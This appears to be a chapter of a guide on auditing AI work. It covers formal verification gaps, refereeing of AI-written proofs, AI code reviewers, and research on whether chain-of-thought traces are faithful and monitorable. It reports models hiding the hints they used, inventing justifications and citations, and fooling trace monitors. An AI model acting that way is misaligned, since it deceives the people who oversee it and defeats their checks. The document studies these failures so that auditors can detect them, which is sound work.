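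Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Clay Institute's problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof and the Lean code to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept both private.

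On 10 November, the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Its members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They released the manuscript only after further criticism, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a physics blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department. Outsiders can now examine both the code and the prose. The committee has also released assessments of OpenAI's claims about two related theories, which the blog calls "highly incomplete".

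The blog's main objection to the existence proof is that it doesn't prove what the official problem asks for. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, an earlier post, quotes the official problem description, in which Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a sequence converge to a limit, but it may establish very little about that limit. The post maintains that OpenAI has proved existence only in this sense.

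Others who know the problem well are more positive. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", and Jaffe himself sits on the committee. Both sides can accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree about whether the theorem answers the question the institute asked. Such a dispute could not arise over Fermat's Last Theorem, but for Yang–Mills theory someone first has to decide what it means for a quantum field theory to exist.

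### Verified software and its specifications

The same method works for software. A programmer or a model writes a formal specification, and a tool proves that the code meets it for every input. Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, let the author state conditions next to the code, then pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean, the author supplies a proof for the kernel to check.

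Here is a Dafny program that should sort the print shop's orders by price:

```
method SortOrders(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the specification, which requires that no item in the result be larger than a later one. The program throws the orders away and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it because an empty list has no items out of sequence. The author forgot to require that the result contain the same orders as the input. With the extra line `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`, Dafny would reject the program.

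Similar gaps occur in professional work. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined a system that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly, so that they don't have to run it again. The system imitates a processor that follows the public RISC-V standard. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 of the processor's instructions. Gunton counts complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 failed in several ways:

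| Fault | Instructions | How an auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| No theorem at all | LUI, AUIPC, LD | Compare the claimed list with the theorems in the code |
| Proof depends on `sorry` | LB, LBU, LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Print the axioms |
| Wrong specification as well | LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Compare the specification with the standard |
| Assumptions that contradict each other | SLTI | Look for a case that satisfies all the assumptions |
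| Assumption that excludes valid inputs | JALR | Run the official tests and read the assumptions |

In the four cases with a wrong specification, the instructions load two or four bytes from memory, but the theorems describe loading a single byte, so finishing the proofs wouldn't have helped. In the SLTI theorem, a copying mistake left in two assumptions, that a certain value is 0 and that it is 1. No input satisfies both, so the proof would have passed even if the code for SLTI had been wrong. The code turned out to be correct.

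Only the JALR instruction had a fault in the code itself. It should add two numbers to get an address and then set the last binary digit to 0, but SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, which excluded the inputs that reveal the fault. Gunton found the fault with the official RISC-V tests, which compare a processor's behaviour with a reference model. On the affected inputs, SP1 crashed rather than accepting a wrong result, and Succinct has since fixed the fault.

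Most of the other faults came to light when Alex Hicks gave an AI agent the JALR case as an example and asked it to review the whole project. The agent listed every theorem with its goal and assumptions, then assessed whether each was reasonable under the standard. An auditor can do the same with any verified program, and should also read the axioms that the project itself declares. This project declares four, including one that assumes a memory check always succeeds, which was added because Lean couldn't work through the loop that performs the check. Gunton considers the assumption correct, but the kernel hasn't confirmed it.

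The project's developers also don't say which version of SP1 they translated into Lean, so even the 51 sound proofs may not apply to the code that customers run.

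## Reading steps and code that no program can settle

Most reasoning never gets a formal proof, and most code has behaviour that no test covers. A reader has to check the rest. Readers miss many errors and also object to correct work, so an auditor needs a procedure for reading and some idea of how far to trust the result.

### Finding the first step that fails

Suppose another shop charges 11 cents a leaflet with no set-up fee, and a customer asks a model how large an order has to be before the print shop is cheaper. The model answers "2,834 leaflets" and gives this argument:

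1. For an order of *n* leaflets, where *n* is over 1,000, the print shop charges 45 + 120 + 0.08(*n* − 1,000) euros, or 85 + 0.08*n*.
2. The other shop charges 0.11*n* euros.
3. For 2,833 leaflets, the print shop charges 311.64 euros and the other shop 311.63.
4. For 2,834 leaflets, the print shop charges 311.72 euros and the other shop 311.74.
5. The print shop is therefore dearer for every order up to 2,833 leaflets and cheaper for every larger one.

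The answer is right. To check the argument, the reader splits it into steps that each make one claim and notes what each step depends on. Step 1 depends on the pricing rule, step 2 on what the customer said, steps 3 and 4 on the first two steps and some arithmetic, and step 5 on steps 3 and 4. The reader then asks whether each step must be true if everything it depends on is true. Step 5 fails because it makes a claim about all order sizes, while steps 3 and 4 compare the shops at only two.

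The reader can confirm that a step is invalid by finding a case in which its supports are true and the step is false. For example, if the other shop had a minimum charge of 60 euros, 100 leaflets would cost 57 euros at the print shop and 60 at the other. Steps 3 and 4 would still be true, but step 5 would be false.

Without a minimum charge, the gap is easy to fill. The print shop's price per leaflet falls as the order grows, while the other shop's stays at 11 cents, so the two prices can cross only once. The auditor records that the answer is right but the argument as written doesn't establish it, and notes how to repair the argument. The gap matters if the customer wants to reuse the argument for a third shop with a minimum charge.

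The reader looks for the first error because later steps may depend on it. If step 1 had said 95 euros instead of 85, the prices in steps 3 and 4 would be wrong too, but there would be only one mistake to fix. The reader then checks which later steps use the wrong statement, since some errors don't affect any later step.

If there isn't time to check everything, the reader should redo the steps the conclusion depends on. The reader should work out each one from what precedes it before reading the model's version, because a fluent derivation is easy to accept without checking. Steps 3 and 4 deserve this treatment here because their margins are only one and two cents.

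Step-level checking first became common as a way to train models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written maths solutions and used them to train a second model to score steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests models on the reader's task. It gives a model 3,400 worked solutions, mostly to competition problems, and asks it to identify the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. These solutions are short compared with a research proof, in which one step may take an expert days to check.

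### Where 39 AI proofs went wrong

The First Proof project, run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on longer arguments. In February, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from the mathematicians' own research whose answers they had not yet published. According to The Sociable, an online news site, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also published attempts, mostly by a model still in training. The company first judged at least five likely to be correct and later six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. These counts are rough because nobody formally graded the first batch.

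In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and obtained 39 proofs. Two or three experts formally refereed each proof without knowing which system had written it. The editors rated five proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. Nine of the rejected proofs came from one system, whose run had technical faults. Of the 29 proofs from the other three systems, 16 needed only minor revisions or none.

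The proofs tended to cover routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at a problem about matroids, structures that generalise independence, was clear until the crucial point. There the model gave one vague paragraph, a claim that "standard arguments" were enough, and citations to important works that were irrelevant to the claim.

In other proofs, a false citation replaced the hard step. For a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. In a probability problem, the same model relied on two lemmas that its sources don't contain. A slightly weaker version of one of them would already imply a form of an open conjecture. The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, told the model not to return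 until it had a complete proof, which may have discouraged it from reporting a gap.

Some false citations are hard to spot. In a proof about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. But the property is labelled the "key point" in the proof, so a reader can see where to look.

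An auditor should therefore start with the step the proof depends on most. This may be a cited theorem that makes the rest easy, or a claim described as "standard" or "well known" at the point where the argument ought to get difficult. The auditor then opens the cited source and compares its conditions with those of the proof. The three academic systems in the test also tried to check citations automatically, but the referees still found many faulty ones.

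It helps to compare the beginning and end of a proof with the question before reading the middle. In two of the rejected proofs, the statement to be proved was the opposite of the correct answer. Another proved a weaker theorem than the problem required, and a fourth started from an invented definition.

Simple tests can also settle a step without any knowledge of the field's methods. One rejected proof rested on two inequalities about the side lengths of a pair of four-dimensional boxes. A referee imagined enlarging both boxes by a factor *c*. The two sides of each inequality then scale differently, as an area and a volume do. The left side grows by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

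Some errors do no harm. One correct proof contained a misleading outline of its own strategy, but no later step used the outline, and the editors asked only for minor revisions. In doubtful cases, the referees called for minor rather than major revisions if they were so confident an expert could fix the fault that they wouldn't need to see the correction. An auditor can grade gaps in the same way, and ask for a new version of any argument whose repair would need checking.

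### Turning claims about code into facts a program can test

A model's explanation of code can also skip the step that matters. These two lines of C++ go through a text one character at a time, starting from position `start`:

```
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)   // version 1
for (i = start; i < len && str[i] != 0; i++)   // version 2
```

The program evaluates the two conditions from left to right and stops at the first false one. If `start` is beyond the end of the text, version 1 reads memory outside the text before checking the position, whereas version 2 checks the position first. An AI agent declared the versions equivalent because it considered only the case where `i` reaches the end in the normal way.

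The example comes from *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a partly automatic check for such answers. After the agent answers, a model restates the relevant code as a list of facts in a fixed vocabulary. The facts record where each variable gets its value, where the program uses it, and which condition must be true before a line runs. For version 2, one fact would be that the program reads `str[i]` only if `i < len`, which is not true of version 1.

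A program written in Datalog, a simple logic language, then compares the two lists. It accepts the versions as equivalent only if every variable of interest in one has a match in the other, computed in the same way under the same conditions. It treats functions with different names as different. This guards against another of the agent's mistakes, which was to assume from their names that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` were exact opposites.

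Sistla and colleagues tested the method on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, got eight wrong. The check caught six of these (75% recall) but also rejected three of the 12 right answers (a 25% false-positive rate), though the sample was tiny.

The catch rate overstates how well the method works. All six errors it caught were false claims of equivalence, and the check returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs. A program that always gave that verdict would have caught the same six errors. The check did better than such a program only on the three pairs it accepted, all of which were equivalent. The researchers had also chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because the vocabulary could express them, and the check gave the wrong verdict on all of the other five.

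An acceptance is therefore stronger evidence than a rejection. The researchers' other experiment, on explanations of why a program had read a variable before giving it a value, also supports this. The check confirmed 18 of 88 valid explanations, or 36 when it combined five attempts at extracting the facts, and none of the 12 invalid ones.

A model writes the facts about the code, and the method does not check that they are true. Sistla and colleagues leave this check to future work and suggest using a compiler or a code-analysis tool. Until then, an auditor can check a sample of the facts by hand, which is quick because each one includes a line number.

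Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, have an agent reason in a structured, semi-formal way before it gives a verdict. They report that the agent reached 93% accuracy on real software patches without running any code. An auditor would also need the recall and the false-positive rate to use that figure.

### What a flag is worth

Most AI reviewers read the code and report problems. Dong used CrossAudit to measure how well this works on the short programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. Of these, 110 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 910 passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra was given the task description and the visible tests, and read all 110 faulty programs and a random 150 of the correct ones eight times each. A program counted as flagged if the model found a problem serious enough to block it in at least one reading.

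A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. These faults are harder to find than most, because every program with an obvious bug had already failed the visible tests.

If we apply the rates to all 1,020 programs, the eight readings flag 33 faulty programs and about 146 correct ones, so only about 18% of the flagged programs are faulty. Of the 841 unflagged programs, 77 (about 9%) are faulty, compared with 10.8% of all the programs. Eight clean readings are therefore barely better evidence that a program is correct than the visible tests alone.

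The 18% could be as low as 10% or as high as 33% at the extremes of Dong's 95% intervals for the two rates. If half of the programs were faulty, the same reader's flags would be right 65% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other readers and settings. The two middle columns give Dong's rates, except for the 4.5%, which is calculated from other figures in the study. The last two columns apply those rates to the 110 faulty and 910 correct programs.

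| Reader | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flags that fall on a faulty program | Unflagged programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 1 reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 22% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18% | 9.2% |
| The same, told to find what the visible tests don't cover | 60.9% | 36.7% | 17% | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 27% | 8.3% |
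| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12% | 10.8% |
| Three models, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 14% | 8.9% |

The extra instruction in the third row doubled the recall, but it also led to more flags on correct programs, so the share of flags that fall on a faulty program hardly changed. A reviewer would have to work through about 400 flags to find 67 faulty programs.

A model may flag a faulty program for a problem other than the one that makes it fail. Dong kept the full text of one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra. The model reported a problem in nine of the 110 faulty programs but described the actual failure in only five to seven of them. The count varies because two raters judged the descriptions and often disagreed, so it depends on how one combines their judgements.

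The auditor should therefore ask the reader for a specific input on which the program goes wrong, and then run the program on it. This turns a reader check into a deterministic one whenever the correct output is clear. Dong tried something similar on 20 correct programs that GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged in a fresh set of readings. Another model extracted inputs from the reported problems, and a program ran both the flagged code and the benchmark's own solution on them. The outputs differed for two of the programs and agreed for nine. For the remaining nine, the reports yielded no usable input.

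### More readings, other models and people

Running the same reader again finds more faults, and recall had not levelled off by the eighth reading, which added 1.9 percentage points. Most of the extra flags are false, though, since going from one reading to eight flags about 21 more faulty programs and 105 more correct ones.

Reading a text repeatedly helps only if the readings differ. Dong's system ran the Claude readers at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained three points of recall between its first reading and its eighth, while GPT-5.6 Terra gained 19.

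This makes it hard to tell whether a reader from another developer does better. GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 26 points after eight readings but 10 after one. The two also differ in which problems they rate as serious, which largely explains Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score in the table. If we count every reported problem, serious or not, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

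A second developer's model may avoid repeating the first model's misreading of a request, but models from different developers can miss the same faults. Even with the 20 readings in the table combined, models from two developers missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs.

Reviews of written reports can also take many rounds. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the raw records, reviewed every report in Dong's project until it had no substantive objections left. This took between three and 21 rounds per report, and the second-to-last round always found a substantive fault. Earlier corrections had introduced some of these faults, so an auditor who asks for a correction should have the whole passage reread. The reviews were reliable for recalculating figures but not for interpreting them.

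There is less evidence on human reviewers. Dong cites a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained as critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people working without help. The models also reported some bugs that did not exist, but people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone.

Nobody knows how often the First Proof referees were wrong, because there is no better verdict to compare theirs with. They agreed on most proofs, but they debated whether to reject one attempt at the matroid problem or ask for major revisions, and they spent a lot of time trying to fill its gap themselves. Expert verdicts can vary a good deal. METR's software maintainers, for example, rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged. For a claim that matters, two people should read the work separately before comparing notes.

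### Telling the reader what to check

A reader can also raise false alarms because it hasn't been told what the code is for. Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra read functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for SciCode, a benchmark that splits each research problem into steps and requires one function per step. The benchmark's tests had classified 81 of the functions as faulty and 374 as correct, of which the reader was given 150.

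In the first round, the task description opened with the whole problem. Over eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 87.7% of the faulty functions and 68.7% of the correct ones. It flagged some functions for not solving the whole problem, though each was meant to do only one step.

Dong then reworded the task without changing the code. The new description named the single function to check, moved the whole problem to the end as background and excluded the functions from earlier steps. The share of correct functions flagged fell to 36.0%, and recall fell to 72.8%. When applied to all 455 functions, the new wording raises the share of flags that fall on faulty code from about 22% to about 30%.

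With the reworded task, a single reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty functions and 19.8% of the correct ones. About 40% of the flagged functions would be faulty, and about 9% of the unflagged ones, compared with 18% of all functions. Seven more readings lower that 9% only to about 8% and add about 60 false flags. On this evidence, describing the task properly is a better use of effort than repeating the reading.

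GPT-5.6 Terra did much better here than on the short programs, probably because there were no visible tests to filter out the easy faults first. Hu and colleagues found that many of SciCode's tests reject correct code, so some of the functions counted as faulty may be correct.

When the description leaves a question open, no amount of reading will settle it. This seems to explain many of the 57 faulty programs that all 20 readings missed. The two models judged the description unclear for 44 of them, but that count is shaky. An earlier classification attributed 46 of the 57 to inputs missing from the visible tests, and a third model, asked a slightly different question, counted only 38 with an unclear description. When the third model was given 11 programs twice, it repeated its verdict on only seven. No person has rated any of the programs.

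Dong also tested the explanation directly. For 32 of the 44 programs, a model added one rule to the task description after seeing the inputs that failed but not the expected outputs. GPT-5.6 Terra then read the same code again. It diagnosed none of the failures with the original description or with filler text of the same length, but nine with the added rule. It diagnosed none of the 23 failures where the rule completely contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes come from only five problems, so the evidence is weak, but it supports getting the client's answers to open questions before anyone reads the code.

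### Errors in scientific papers

Finding mistakes in a finished paper is harder still. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues, tests models on errors serious enough to need a published correction. Dong reports that no model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and that at most 6.1% of the errors a model reported were on the benchmark's list. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. The 6.1% figure may be too harsh, because a real error that nobody had noticed before would not be on the list.

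Today's models are much stronger and have higher recall on newer tests, such as Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test of mismatches between papers and code. In a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer, AI reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but they also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. At those rates, if one script in ten were faulty, between 18% and 40% of the flagged scripts would have real flaws.

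According to Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that an AI auditor detected known pitfalls in AI-run research projects far better when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper. An auditor who has those files should give them to the reader with the report.

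## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

Checking that every step of a trace is valid doesn't show whether the model reached its answer by those steps. A language model computes each word through many numerical operations, but the trace contains only the words. Something in the prompt can affect those operations, and so the answer, without appearing in the trace.

In the leaflet example, a derivation written to fit the colleague's 293 euros is valid but unfaithful. If a model instead misreads the order as 2,060 leaflets and writes out the calculation it used, the trace is faithful even though the answer is wrong, and the reader can see where the model went wrong.

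Tests of faithfulness therefore change something in the question or the trace and look at what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

To run a hint test, the auditor could ask the model for the prices of 200 orders, then ask again with a remark from a colleague who names a wrong price. Where the answer moves to the colleague's figure, the auditor reads the trace to see whether it credits the remark. The measure is

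acknowledgement rate = traces that credit the hint / answers that the hint changed

If the remark changes 50 answers and 12 of those 50 traces credit it, the rate is 12/50, or 24%. The other 150 answers don't count because the remark had no visible effect on them. A trace that repeats the colleague's figure and then appears to derive it from scratch shouldn't count as crediting the remark.

Some answers would have matched the hint anyway, especially on multiple-choice questions. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this with a method they share with researchers at OpenAI. They ask the same question many times with and without the hint. If the model gives the hinted answer in a share *p*₁ of runs with the hint and *p*₀ without it, then at least

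*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the hinted answers must owe something to the hint. Suppose a model picks option B in 60% of runs with a hint and 20% without. *R* is then 40/60, or two thirds. If only 15% of the traces that end in B credit the hint, the score is 0.15 divided by 0.67, or about 0.22, where 1 is the highest possible score.

The calculation doesn't identify which of the B answers the hint caused. It describes how a model tends to behave, so an auditor with a single trace can't use it to decide whether that trace is faithful. A model could also get a perfect score by always crediting everything in the prompt, which wouldn't help the reader learn what influenced the answer.

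In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put biases in prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

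These models had no training in long reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two reasoning models by adding hints to questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer in the question's metadata. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so, but their written reasoning often gave invented arguments for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint.

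### What counts as admitting the hint

These rates depend heavily on who or what reads the traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic methods to traces from open-weight reasoning models. A judge based on Claude Sonnet rated 69.7% of the traces faithful, while a combination of keyword rules and a smaller model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Both put the models in roughly the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. The 69.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25%, because the questions, hints and readers all differed.

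Researchers also disagree about what the hint test measures. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the steps of a trace without appearing in it. For example, a model that has seen the colleague's 293 might get 297 at first, look for a mistake, find a real one and arrive at 293. The trace wouldn't mention the colleague, but the correction would still have produced the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A missing mention therefore shows that the trace is incomplete, but showing that the steps played no part in the answer requires another test.

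### Cutting or corrupting the trace

The auditor can also keep the question fixed and change the trace. The simplest way is to cut the trace off after each step and make the model answer immediately. If its answer after the first sentence, or with no trace at all, matches its answer after the full trace, the remaining text probably had little effect on the answer.

In another version, the auditor plants a mistake in the trace and has the model continue from that point. The leaflet trace gives 120 euros for the first 1,000 leaflets and 128 for the rest. If the auditor changes 128 to 138, a model that relies on the trace should answer 303 euros. If it still answers 293, it may not have used the trace, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down. The auditor can separate these explanations to some extent by planting mistakes that are hard to detect,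 such as a wrong figure supposedly copied from a document that is no longer in the model's context.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this set of tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that the trace changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks. Larger models tended to depend less on their traces, probably because they could do more of these tasks without them. Faithfulness therefore depends partly on how hard the task is for a particular model.

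Testing whether an answer changes when the reasoning trace is changed requires control over the text that the model treats as its own earlier output. Anyone can edit this text with an open-weight model, but providers of closed models generally don't let customers edit the raw trace or even see it. If the answer changes with the trace, it depends on the text in some way, but the text may still leave out other influences on the answer.

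Looking inside the network gives more direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model searching code for security flaws. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity, to tell whether the trace identified a flaw. The probe worked well, but a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the probe may just have detected information already in the text.

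They then suppressed the pattern that the probe had found. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the internal counterpart of the written step influences the answer, but the margin is small.

### Asking the question both ways

An auditor can detect unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint by checking whether a model contradicts itself. The print shop charges 311.64 euros for 2,833 leaflets, and the other shop charges 311.63. The auditor asks in one conversation whether the print shop is more expensive, and in another whether the other shop is more expensive. If the model answers "yes" to both, one answer is wrong. If it does this consistently, and the written reasoning is plausible each time, something other than that reasoning is determining the answer, perhaps a general tendency to say yes.

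In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to compare two things, such as which of two places lies further south, and then asked again with the two reversed. They repeated each question several times to separate systematic bias from random mistakes. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself on 13% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. Reasoning models did so much less often, with rates of 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some traces used different facts for the two versions of a question, so each argument looked sound on its own.

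Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test but mentioned only a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's. The results are compatible because this test checks for a bias the model already has, while Anthropic's checks for an influence the tester adds. A low rate on one is therefore weak evidence about the rate on the other.

This is the easiest test for an auditor, since it works with any model and requires only the answers. It suits comparisons and yes-or-no questions best. To test a recommendation, the auditor can swap the order of the options or the names of the suppliers and check whether the recommended offer stays the same.

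### Can a trace be useful if it is incomplete?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that traces are unreliable as explanations. Its evidence comes mostly from hint tests and from experiments in which editing the trace left the answer unchanged. For instance, a doctor who reads a model's reasons for a diagnosis may believe she knows what the model considered, even though those reasons omit the decisive factor.

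Others reply that a trace can be useful without being a complete explanation. They are mainly interested in monitorability, which OpenAI researchers define as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor may be a person or another model. If a trace contains the line "I'll make the test return true", a monitor can catch the cheating even if the trace leaves out much of what led the model to that idea.

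They also point out that most hint tests use hints that are easy to follow. A model can copy a colleague's figure without any intermediate work, so it doesn't need to write anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints harder, so that a model had to work through several steps to use them, and the traces then nearly always showed that work. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish a trace that rationalises an answer the model already has from a trace in which the model works out the answer. In the second case, they argue, the model has to write down what it needs, and a monitor can read it.

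*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, supports a cautious version of this view. It recommends that developers monitor traces alongside other safety methods, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor them may not last. It also leaves open how much of the success so far came from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their only tending to (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). The difference matters because further training can remove a tendency more easily than a need.

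OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests to measure this. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor judges what it did. Depending on the test, the monitor judges whether a planted change affected the answer, which method the model used (for instance, which theorem in a maths problem), or whether the result has some property, such as cheating in code. Monitors that could read the reasoning trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer traces generally helped.

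### When the trace is necessary and still leaves something out

Bürger and colleagues tested a gap in the argument from necessity. A model may need a trace to solve a problem without needing it for the influence the monitor is meant to detect. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They measured the effect of an attribute by removing the sentence that contained it and comparing the answers over many runs. They then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a trace, which rules out the possibility that the trace was rationalising an answer the model already had.

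In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either one in their reasoning, though they often repeated the patient's details at the start. The researchers had another model read and label the traces. They checked a sample of 30 by hand and agreed with its labels about 95% of the time.

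The patient's sex and the thyroxine field influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote in its trace, though a reader of the trace would not have found that influence. To check whether the model took these attributes into account only when it gave the answer, the researchers took traces written without the attribute and stopped each one where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the attribute to the prompt and had the model answer from the same trace. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

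This doesn't refute the results from METR and Google DeepMind, where models needed several steps to use the hints. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when a model needs enough consecutive steps to process the influence, but they haven't tested this. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, and all the tasks were harmless, so it's unclear how well the figures apply to the biggest models or to deliberate misconduct.

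How much an auditor can conclude from a trace that doesn't mention an influence depends on the kind of influence. If the auditor suspects that the model searched for the test answers and built its code around them, a long, detailed trace with no sign of this is fairly good evidence against it. But a trace that doesn't mention the client's stated preference or a patient's sex is hardly any evidence that this didn't tilt a judgement, so the auditor has to change the prompt and ask again.

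### The monitor can also fail

Even a faithful trace helps only if the reader can judge it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to label 59 security analyses by the DeepSeek model as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave the jury the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer for each analysis. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

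In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that a hidden null character, which marks the end of a string in C, could make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted the claim. But the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the flaw doesn't exist. A human expert with the same material rejected the analysis.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted hints that appealed to an authority. A monitor given the trace correctly identified the answers that had changed, but the trace added nothing, because a simple rule that used only the final answer identified them too. Anyone who reports that reading traces catches a problem should therefore run the same check without the traces.

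A reviewer who reads the trace can miss more violations than one who sees only the actions. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in the records of GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full trace. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. A plausible explanation in the trace may have reassured the monitor, and AISI warns that related models can share blind spots. An auditor can guard against false reassurance by judging the actions and code before reading the trace.

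### Training and the trace

Modern reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model grades their attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader deducted points for any trace that relied on a colleague's figure, a model could avoid the penalty by calculating the answer itself, but it could also keep using the figure and stop mentioning it. Because the grader can't distinguish the two, the training may reward the model for leaving the figure out of the trace while still relying on it.

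OpenAI therefore tries to hide traces from the automated graders it uses in training, but it has disclosed that graders saw them in some of the training of its recent models. It looked for damage to monitorability and presented evidence that there was none. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Independent reviews like this matter because an auditor can't check a developer's training from outside.

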